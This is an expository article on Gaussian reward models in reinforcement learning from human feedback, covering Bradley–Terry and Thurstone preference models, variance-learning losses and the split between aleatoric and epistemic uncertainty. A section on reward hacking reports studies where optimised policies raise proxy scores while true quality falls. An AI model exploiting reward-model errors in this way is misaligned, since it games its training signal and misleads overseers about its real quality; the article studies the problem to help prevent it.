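# Gaussian Uncertainty in Learned Reward Functions and Its Effect on Risk-Sensitive Policies

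## Learned reward functions and what a single score leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function scores each action, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. In a board game, the rules determine the score. Nobody has a formula for scoring a helpful answer or a well-scrambled egg, so engineers collect human judgements and fit a function to them, called a reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, points out that most reward models output one score per action and ignore the uncertainty that comes from limited feedback. A Gaussian reward model outputs a mean and a variance instead. Its designers want the variance to be large where the evidence about what people want is ambiguous, so that a system trained on it can hold back from actions whose high scores rest on little evidence.

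### States, actions and return

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step t the agent finds itself in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) is the rule, in practice usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return adds up the rewards along the way:

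r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its undiscounted value. The return varies from run to run because both the policy and the environment involve chance, and standard training maximises the average return, called the expected return. This average doesn't measure how widely returns vary. A policy that always earns 1 has the same expected return as one that earns 0 or 2 on a coin flip, but a risk-sensitive objective treats them differently.

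Text generation fits the same framework. In Sun and van der Schaar's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. Only the reward is not given. Work on fine-tuning often uses a coarser description, which treats the whole prompt x as the state and the whole response y as the action, and handles each prompt separately. The return is then a single reward r(x, y). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) present this version for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The same simplification doesn't work for a walking robot, because each step changes which states come next.

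### Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons

One way to learn a reward function is from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, whereas imitation learning copies the behaviour directly. More than one reward function will fit the demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour optimal, so inverse reinforcement learning needs further assumptions to choose one. It also needs someone who can demonstrate the task, which is difficult when the robot has many joints and a body very different from a human's.

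Ratings require less effort. A person gives each response a number, and the model learns to predict it by minimising the squared error. Comparisons require even less, because the person only has to pick the better of two responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to deep reinforcement learning. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one in three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no ready-made reward function.

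In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness rating on a five-point scale, so comparisons pick up differences that a coarse scale misses.

A comparison gives no score, however, so something has to connect the two. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in scores:

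P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

If y₁ scores 2 and y₂ scores 1, a difference of 1, the model predicts that people choose y₁ about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −log P(the observed choice). With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose y₁ and 1.31 if they chose y₂.

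Whenever two scores differ by 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring response, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and the zero point is arbitrary. The model allows for inconsistent choices, but it can't represent one response as harder to judge than another. Christiano and colleagues added a little noise by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, but this rate is also the same for every pair.

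### Training a policy on the scores

With a reward model in hand, one could simply search for the policy with the highest expected score. In practice engineers also charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective for each prompt is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation is over responses from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving.

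This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Inside the expectation, the objective is r − β log(π/π_ref), which equals −β log(π / [π_ref exp(r/β)]). Dividing the bracket by Z(x) turns it into the distribution π*, and the objective becomes −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π = π*. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change π*, because Z(x) cancels it.

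Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and their scores are 2 and 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy favors the higher-scoring response 73 to 27. At β = 0.1, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. The exponential also amplifies errors in the score, so at β = 0.1, a score that is too high by 0.5 multiplies a response's weight by nearly 150. The formula does not account for how much evidence supports r.

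### Reward hacking and the gold-reward test

Every reward model has errors, and optimisation moves the policy towards actions that the model scores too highly. This leads to reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching gain in true quality. Detecting

how much reward hacking occurs requires measuring true quality throughout training, and collecting that many human labels is very expensive.

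In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by treating the output of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. For the optimisation they used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

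The proxy score kept going up. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold curves followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a reflects the early gains and b the rate at which errors in the proxy eat them up. Under best-of-n the peak comes at d = a/2b, and anything beyond that is wasted or worse. More comparisons gave better gold scores and a smaller fall, though below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. The KL penalty disappointed. It made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping the run early, but bought no extra gold reward at a given distance from the start (Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings). The test has a blind spot too, since a flaw that proxy and gold model share will not show up in the gap between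 them.

Those were GPT-3-era models, but *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in training on rubrics, where the score comes from a checklist of criteria. On one medical benchmark outside the training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the process, but each round helps less than the last.

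Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much additional data helps by repeating the test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since √log M rises by only about 40% across their 500-fold range of data. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fits almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Their experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy, but their theory implies that the distance a policy can usefully move from its reference grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data used to learn the score.

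*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case of a harmless error, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. It ranks all responses correctly, so selecting on it cannot make things systematically worse. Gao and colleagues work through a noisier case, in which the proxy equals a normally distributed gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise. Selecting for high proxy scores still raises the gold reward, by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) times the proxy's gain. If the two variances are equal, half the apparent improvement is real. The gold reward never falls in this case, so the falling curves need another explanation, possibly uneven noise. When some actions have much noisier scores than others, the highest scores come mostly from the noisy ones, and true quality can drop as selection tightens.

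### Two actions with the same score

Suppose raters score two responses to the same prompt. A thousand people rate response A, and all of them give it about 1.0. Two people rate response B, and they give it 3 and −1. A least-squares fit to these ratings assigns 1.0 to both responses, so the factor exp(r/β) is the same for A and B at every value of β. But two more ratings would barely change A's score, while they could move B's to 2 or 0. A real network's scores also depend on ratings of similar responses, so the two scores might not be exactly equal, but they would still leave out this difference in uncertainty.

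Such score differences also arise when the data stay the same. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same dataset with identical settings and got widely different scores for one factual answer about who created Superman. They also simulated a choice among three actions in which the worst action had the least reliable estimate. A policy based on the estimates alone did worse than its starting point, a uniform random choice, in 39% of 1,000 draws. When the policy also took the variances into account, the figure fell to 0.15%. The simulation supplied the correct variances, so the improvement shows roughly how much perfect variances could help. The benefit of learned variances would depend on their accuracy.

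Standard data preparation makes that harder. In the HelpSteer2 comparisons, three to five annotators judged most pairs on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest judgements, then dropped the 10% of tasks where those three still differed widely and the 22% of samples where the rounded average was zero. This raised agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.878, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Such filtering is sensible for fitting a single score, but it discards some of the best evidence for a model that is supposed to predict where people disagree.

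### The Gaussian distribution

The simplest way to attach a spread to a score is the Gaussian or normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its density is

p(r) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(r − μ)² / 2σ²)

A Gaussian distribution is centred on its mean μ. Its variance σ² is the average squared distance from the mean, and the square root of the variance, the standard deviation σ, is in the same units as the reward. About 68% of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Because μ and σ² determine the whole distribution, a network can describe it with two outputs, one more than an ordinary reward model has.

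In this example, response A has a Gaussian reward with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Response B has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, which is the spread of its two ratings. B's reward has a 31% chance of being below zero, while A's chance is negligible because zero is ten standard deviations from its mean. The difference between two independent Gaussian quantities is also Gaussian, with the means subtracted and the variances added, so A minus B has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4.01. The two responses are therefore equally likely to turn out better, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from B.

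The bell curve is symmetric with a single peak, which for B falls at 1.0, a rating that neither person gave. It is also unclear what σ should describe. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) treats the predicted variance as a measure of ambiguity in the human data. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a variance is useful against reward hacking only if it tracks what the model does not know because it lacks data. Response B has both kinds of uncertainty, but many cases have only one.

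Two questions about Gaussian reward models are whether their predicted variance rises where the evidence is ambiguous, and whether using that variance, for example by subtracting a multiple of it from the mean, makes policies more robust. Greater robustness would not by itself show that the variance tracks ambiguity, because any penalty that keeps a policy near familiar actions may reduce reward hacking, regardless of what the penalty measures.

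## How a model predicts a mean and a variance for each action

Annotators provide ratings or comparisons but no variances, so the model has to learn the variance from how well its predicted means fit their judgements. What the variance measures depends heavily on the loss function.

### Two outputs on a shared network

A reward model for text usually starts as a language model. Its layers turn the prompt and response into a list of several thousand numbers, h(x, y), and a final layer turns that list into predictions about the next token. Engineers remove the final layer and put in a single set of weights, so that the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. A Gaussian reward model has a second set of weights for the variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, define the two outputs as

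μ(x, y) = w₁ · h(x, y)

σ²(x, y) = softplus(w₂ · h(x, y))

where softplus(a) = log(1 + eᵃ). A weighted sum can be negative and a variance can't, so the softplus function converts any number into a positive one. The common alternative is to treat the second output as log σ and take its exponential. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM), do this. The choice affects how sensitive the variance is. An output of 5 means a variance of about 5 under softplus, but a standard deviation of 148 and a variance of about 22,000 under the exponential.

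Both outputs depend on the same h, so the model can assign a variance to a response that nobody has judged. If responses with certain features received unpredictable ratings in training, a new response with those features will get a large variance. Sharing h also lets errors in learning the variance make the predicted mean less accurate, which some designs avoid by using two separate networks. For a robot, the network takes a physical state and an action as input instead of text, and the two outputs work the same way.

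### Learning from numerical ratings

Suppose a person gives a response the rating R. Taking the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density gives the loss for that rating:

L = ½ log σ² + (R − μ)² / 2σ² + constant

This loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Its first term increases with the variance. Its second term is the squared error divided by the variance, so a larger variance reduces the penalty for any error.

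If the rating is 4 and the predicted mean is 2, the residual (the gap between them) is 2. Without the constant term, the loss is 2.0 for a variance of 1, 1.19 for a variance of 4, and 1.51 for a variance of 16. The loss is always lowest when the variance equals the squared residual, here 4. Training can therefore reduce the loss from a large residual either by moving the mean towards the rating or by raising the variance until an error of that size is unsurprising.

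When one response has several ratings, the best mean is their average and the best variance is their average squared distance from that average. A thousand ratings split evenly between 3 and −1 would give the same mean of 1 and variance of 4 as the two ratings of response B in the earlier example, so the fitted variance does not reflect how many people rated the response.

The variance is harder to learn when each response has only one rating. A network flexible enough to match every rating exactly has no residuals, so it can lower the loss without limit by shrinking σ² towards zero. Only the need to fit many similar responses with the same weights prevents this. The method is well known for predicting variances that are too small.

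### A large variance can hide a bad fit

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found that the loss can also spoil the means. The cause lies in its gradients, which determine how strongly each rating pushes on the two outputs:

gradient for μ: (μ − R) / σ²

gradient for σ²: (σ² − (R − μ)²) / 2σ⁴

The size of the gradient for μ is the size of the residual divided by the variance. Suppose one response has a residual of 2 and a variance of 4, and another has a residual of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, so that each variance equals the squared residual. The gradient is 2/4 = 0.5 for the badly fitted response and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the well-fitted one, which is 20 times as large. Under ordinary squared error, the gradient equals the residual, so the badly fitted response would have the larger gradient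 by a factor of 20.

Early in training, the network fits some regions of the data better than others. Where it fits badly, the predicted variance grows to match the errors. The larger variance shrinks the gradient on the mean, so the mean can stay wrong.

Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a sine curve of height 0.4 with very little noise (a standard deviation of 0.01). A network trained with squared error learned the curve in about 100,000 updates. After 10 million updates with the Gaussian loss, a network had fitted only part of the curve and predicted a large variance for the rest. The same problem occurred with most of the network sizes and learning rates they tried. In another test, a model had to predict how a sliding object would move. Training effectively ignored the most important examples, in which the object was part of a non-trivial physical interaction. Those examples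 were hard to fit but not especially noisy.

If training never gets the mean right for a type of response, a reward model could make the same error and assign that type a high variance even though people judge it consistently.

The remedy multiplies each example's loss by σ²ᵏ and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. (Seitzer and colleagues write β for the exponent k and call the loss β-NLL. It has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) The push on the mean becomes

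(μ − R) / σ²⁻²ᵏ

At k = 0 this is the original loss, and at k = 1 the mean trains exactly as it would under squared error. At k = 0.5, the two responses above have equal influence on the mean, since 2/2 = 0.1/0.1. This value generally gave the best balance between accurate means and good variances and is the recommended starting point. On a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects, k = 0.5 cut the typical prediction error by about 40% compared with the original loss, and the predicted distributions fitted new data better.

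The remedy recovers only part of the lost accuracy in the predicted means. Plain squared error gave the most accurate means, or statistically tied for the most accurate, on all 12 standard regression datasets tested. The original Gaussian loss did so on five and the k = 0.5 version on seven.

### Attribute ratings in the Uncertainty-aware Reward Model

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, applied the Gaussian loss to reward models for language. They trained existing reward models with 8 billion parameters for one pass over HelpSteer2, whose annotators scored each response separately on attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. For each attribute, the model outputs a mean and the logarithm of a standard deviation. The training loss is the sum of the Gaussian losses for each attribute, which assumes that their errors are independent. This assumption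 is convenient but doubtful, because a rater who misreads a response may misjudge both its helpfulness and its coherence.

A weighted sum then combines the attribute scores into one reward. The weights are either fixed in advance or come from a small extra network. Lou and colleagues measure uncertainty by adding up the attribute variances without weighting them. If the attributes were independent and the weights wᵢ were fixed, the variance of the reward would be the sum of wᵢ²σᵢ². The unweighted sum can therefore come mostly from an attribute that barely affects the reward.

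They also tried a different loss. It draws a random score from the predicted distribution, r = μ + ασ with α a standard normal draw, and penalises the squared distance between r and the rating. This sounds like a way to learn a distribution, but averaging over α gives

E[(r − R)²] = (μ − R)² + σ²

A larger variance always increases the loss, so training drives the variance down for every response, however much people disagree. In practice, the second output shrank to around 0.01. Lou and colleagues suggest that the remaining variance reflects the model's familiarity with an input more than the spread of human preferences. The variances stayed at a reasonable size under the Gaussian likelihood.

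RewardBench, the benchmark used to compare the methods, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it ranks the better response higher.

| Training method | Starting from Fsfairx-RM | Starting from Skywork-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 84.4 | 92.5 |
| Single score, no variance | 88.3 | 92.0 |
| Sampled score, squared error | 89.9 | 92.9 |
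| Gaussian likelihood | 87.6 | 91.7 |

The sampled version had the best rankings, but it drives the variance towards zero. The Gaussian likelihood did slightly worse than a single score from both starting points. Seitzer and colleagues' account of weakened means could explain this, but the differences are small and nobody tested that explanation here. Lou and colleagues attribute the sampled version's success to the noise, which may make the model more robust, but they use the likelihood version wherever they need an uncertainty estimate.

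### Comparisons and the Thurstone model

Most preference data consist of comparisons, which give no number to subtract μ from. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone developed a way to model comparisons in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He supposed that each specimen in a comparison, such as a sample of handwriting, sets off a reaction in the observer, which he called the "discriminal process". The reaction to the same specimen varies from one occasion to the next. His *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927) describes a judgement as depending mainly on the two specimens' magnitudes and on the variability of the reaction to each. In a Gaussian reward model, these correspond to the predicted means and variances for the two actions being compared.

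Suppose that response 1 has a utility U₁, drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and response 2 has a utility U₂ with mean μ₂ and variance σ₂². The person prefers whichever draw is higher. If the draws are independent, the difference U₁ − U₂ is Gaussian with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². The person prefers response 1 when this difference is above zero. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the difference into a standard normal variable Z, and the condition becomes

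Z > −(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

The bell curve is symmetric, so the probability of this is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With a mean gap of 1 and a total variance of 1, the probability is 84%. Raising the total variance to 4 lowers it to 69%.

Thurstone gave an example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927). The standard deviation of observers' reactions is 1.5 times as large for specimen B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. B's mean is one of A's standard deviations above A's mean, and C's mean is one of B's standard deviations above B's. The gap between B and C is 50% wider than the gap between A and B, yet observers should prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time. A model with the same noise for every specimen would have to assign the two gaps the same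 width.

In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), Thurstone also called this spread the "dispersion or ambiguity of each stimulus" and described quantifying it as a troublesome problem. One reason is that every judgement mixes at least two dispersions, so nobody can observe one alone (*A Mental Unit of Measurement*, 1927).

Training a network with this formula means minimising −log Φ(…) for the choice the person made. Fang and colleagues train on the fraction of annotators who preferred each response, rather than on a single majority label. If three of four annotators chose y₁, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 75% probability of choosing y₁, whereas a majority label would push the prediction towards 100%.

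The Bradley–Terry model also follows from adding random noise to each score, but the noise has a fixed size and follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a slightly different shape from a Gaussian. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution with a variance of π²/3, or about 3.3. A Thurstone model with that total variance gives a preference probability of 71% for a mean gap of 1, close to Bradley–Terry's 73%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a probabilistic reward model. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an intermediate version, which divides the score difference by a noise scale that depends on the prompt. This version can represent some prompts as harder to judge than others, but both responses to a prompt have the same noise.

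### PURM's averaged logistic function

Sun and colleagues keep the logistic function and make the scores random. In PURM, each response has a Gaussian reward, and the preference probability is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over all possible pairs of rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = ∫∫ s(r₁ − r₂) N(r₁; μ₁, σ₁²) N(r₂; μ₂, σ₂²) dr₁ dr₂

Here s is the logistic function and N is the Gaussian density. The logistic function depends only on the difference z = r₁ − r₂, which is itself Gaussian, so the double integral becomes a single one:

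P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = ∫ s(z) N(z; μ₁ − μ₂, σ₁² + σ₂²) dz

This integral has no simple formula, so PURM estimates it by sampling. It draws standard normal values ε, computes

z = (μ₁ − μ₂) + ε √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

for each draw, and averages s(z). Writing z this way, which machine-learning researchers call the reparameterisation trick, puts all the randomness in ε. The network's outputs enter through ordinary arithmetic, so training can compute how a small change in any mean or variance would alter the result.

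For example, suppose the mean gap is 1. With no variance, the probability is s(1) = 0.73, the same as in Bradley–Terry. If the gap has a variance of 4, its standard deviation is 2, so draws of −1, 0 and 1 for ε give z values of −1, 1 and 3. The logistic function of these values is 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95, and their average is 0.65. The exact answer is also about 0.65, but this close match is luck, because three draws would normally be far too few.

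| Variance of the gap (mean gap of 1) | Thurstone probability | PURM probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The two models differ most when the variance is small. In the Thurstone model, the variance is the only source of inconsistent choices, so without it the response with the higher mean is always chosen. PURM also has logistic noise, so its variance accounts only for inconsistency beyond what Bradley–Terry already allows. Variances from the two models are therefore not directly comparable.

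Sun and colleagues trained PURM from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four public preference datasets. Adding the variance did not reduce ranking accuracy in this case. PURM ranked 84.2% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 84.8% for the average score of five such models.

### Why the variance shrinks on some pairs and grows on others

The curvature of the logistic function lets PURM learn which pairs should have a large variance without any variance labels. The function rises steeply around zero and flattens out towards 1 on the right and 0 on the left. To the right of zero the curve bends downwards, so spreading z around a positive value lowers the function's average, because the function falls more on the low side than it rises on the high side. Spreading z around a negative value raises the average, because the curve bends upwards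 there.

If the model ranks a pair correctly, with the preferred response ahead by 1, increasing the variance of the gap from 0 to 4 lowers the probability of the observed choice from 0.73 to 0.65 and raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.43. Training therefore shrinks the variance. If the preferred response is behind by 1, the same increase raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.35 and lowers the loss from 1.31 to 1.05, so training increases the variance. Part of the Gaussian always lies on the other side of zero from the mean, but more of it lies on the mean's side, so training still changes the variance in the same direction.

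This depends on averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. With only one draw per pair, the expected loss would be the average of −log s(z), which is convex in z. Extra variance would then raise the loss on every pair, correctly ranked or not, and training would shrink the variance everywhere, as in the sampled regression that Lou and colleagues tried. An implementation of PURM needs enough draws per pair to avoid this.

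The Thurstone loss works in the same direction. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, who train Gaussian reward models for images and video, derive its gradient. With m for the preferred response's mean minus the rejected one's, V for the total variance and φ for the standard normal density, the gradient with respect to V is

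[φ(m/√V) / Φ(m/√V)] · m / (2V^(3/2))

Every factor except m is positive, so the sign of m determines whether the variance falls or rises. When m = 0, the variance does not change.

These pushes make the variance respond to disagreement. Suppose 70% of raters prefer y₁, but the model has a mean gap of 1 and a total variance of 1, so it predicts 84%. Each rater who prefers y₁ pushes the variance down, and each dissenter pushes it up about five times as hard. If the means stay fixed, the variance rises to about 3.6, where the prediction is 70%. But shrinking the mean gap to 0.52, with the variance still at 1, would match the raters equally well, and comparisons alone can't show which change is right.

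The model may also misrank an unambiguous pair because its means are wrong. Raising the variance then lowers the loss without correcting the error. However large the variance, the model gives the preferred response a probability below one half, so the loss stays above log 2, or about 0.69, until the means change order. The larger variance also slows that change. With the Thurstone loss and a preferred response whose mean is lower by 1, increasing the total variance from 1 to 4 reduces the size of the gradient on the mean gap from about 1.5 to 0.6. Seitzer and colleagues found a similar problem with numerical targets.

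Li and colleagues add two terms to the loss to counter this. One penalises the logarithm of each variance, and the other penalises pairs whose means are not far enough apart in the right direction. Across three image models, their version was 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points more accurate on average than an earlier one whose variance depended only on the amount of noise in the image. The extra terms may account for some of that gain.

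### Gaussian processes and the first learned reward distributions

Before researchers built neural networks that output a mean and a variance, they obtained both from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process treats the unknown utilities of all items as jointly Gaussian, with strong correlations between the utilities of similar items. Observing a choice between two items therefore also changes the estimates for items similar to them, while the variance stays large for items unlike any in the data.

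Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined this with Thurstone's formula. They assumed that every judgement contains Gaussian noise of the same variance σ², and that the utilities themselves are uncertain because the data are limited. For two new items r and s, the predicted probability that people prefer r is

Φ((μᵣ − μₛ) / σ*), with σ*² = 2σ² + Σᵣᵣ + Σₛₛ − 2Σᵣₛ

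The term 2σ² is the noise in the judgements. Σᵣᵣ and Σₛₛ are the remaining uncertainties about the two utilities, and Σᵣₛ is their covariance, which measures how strongly the two utilities vary together. If σ² is 0.5, each utility has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, the total variance is 1.2, and a gap of 1 between the means gives a probability of 82%. Without the covariance, the total would be 3 and the probability 72%. When two responses are nearly identical, most of the uncertainty about their utilities is shared and cancels out of the comparison. A network with two outputs per response has no covariance term, so it can't represent this cancellation.

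The computation required by Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process method grows with the cube of the number of items, so doubling the items takes about eight times the computation. The approach remains useful on smaller problems. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses it to help people find a language model they like from a short series of comparisons, because the approach gives a usable estimate of uncertainty after only a few choices.

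*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2022) challenges a more basic assumption, that a single utility can rank all the items. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Thurstone formula can't reproduce this cycle, whatever the variances, because the item with the higher mean always has a better than even chance of being preferred.

Levine, Popović and Koltun's *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011) brought Gaussian processes to inverse reinforcement learning. Their method learned rewards from demonstrations, assuming that a demonstrator follows a path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. It estimated rewards at a chosen set of states, and the Gaussian process predicted a mean and a variance for the reward at each of the others. Fitting the model properly required averaging over all these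 possible rewards, which had no closed-form solution. Levine and colleagues therefore set the variance to zero and used only the mean, reasoning that it was the most likely reward for a new state, so the policy received a single number for each state. The Gaussian process still helped to find a flexible reward function. In a 32-by-32 grid world, 16 demonstrations were enough to learn rewards that led to policies about as good as those from the true reward.

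## What the variance stands for: noisy labels, disagreement and missing evidence

Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process kept noise in the judgements separate from the remaining uncertainty about the utilities. A network with one variance output represents both with a single number. Noise in the judgements is called aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty due to limited data is called epistemic uncertainty. More data of the same kind reduces only the epistemic part.

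Let Y be a judgement, X the prompt and responses that the person judges, and θ the model's parameters, which the data never settle completely. The law of total variance, which *RewardUQ* applies to preferences, splits the variance of Y into two terms:

Var[Y | X] = Var_θ(E[Y | X, θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | X, θ])

The first term is epistemic and measures how much the prediction varies across the plausible values of θ. The second is aleatoric and measures the average noise that would remain if we knew the correct θ.

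Suppose ratings of a response have a standard deviation of 2, and only those ratings carry information about its mean rating. After n ratings, the variance of the next one is 4/n + 4, where 4/n is the epistemic part and 4 is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part falls from 2 after two ratings to 0.004 after a thousand, but the aleatoric part, which is the only part the Gaussian likelihood fits, stays at 4.

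For comparisons, the total variance doesn't determine how much of it is epistemic. Let Y be 1 if the person prefers y₁ and 0 otherwise. In all three situations below, the predicted probability that Y = 1 is 50%.

| Equally plausible chances that people prefer y₁ | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

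The division also depends on the model's inputs. Differences between annotators count as noise if the model receives only the prompt and response, but it can learn to predict many of them if it also receives the annotator's identity.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

Suppose an annotator compares the same two long proofs on two days and picks a different winner each time. If the proofs are hard to judge, their predicted variance should be large. More judgements will make the estimated mean more precise but won't reduce this variance. A risk-averse policy gains little by penalising it, because random errors in both directions tend to cancel out. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a version of this for comparisons, showing that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their average utility if the noise is independent and has the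 same distribution for every response. The proof doesn't cover responses with unequal noise, which are the ones a Gaussian reward model is meant to describe.

Sometimes the inconsistency comes mainly from the annotator rather than the response. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the score difference between two responses by a scale that depends on the annotator's characteristics. For a difference of 1, an annotator with a scale of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with a scale of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. They compute confidence intervals for the rewards and choose the sampled response whose interval has the highest lower bound. Under their assumptions, the expected gap between this choice and the best one shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as much data roughly halves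 it. The method penalizes only the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Careless annotators widen the intervals because their labels carry less information.

A response unlike anything in the training data calls for more caution, because its predicted mean is close to a guess. Its variance should be large, and collecting judgements of similar responses would reduce it. But the model extrapolates the variance from the features h, so it can assign a small variance to an unfamiliar response that shares features with consistently rated ones.

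Researchers often use ensembles to estimate this kind of uncertainty. Lou and colleagues train several Gaussian models and take the largest gap between their scores. They also use the largest variance that any member predicts, which they describe as covering both kinds of uncertainty. The law of total variance doesn't support that description. If three members predict means of −2, 1 and 4, each with a variance of 0.1, the largest predicted variance is 0.1 even though the variance between the means is 6.

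Ensemble disagreement is an imperfect guide to a model's errors. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes a test on synthetic data with exactly known aleatoric uncertainty. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty predicted the model's errors only moderately well, though larger ensembles did better.

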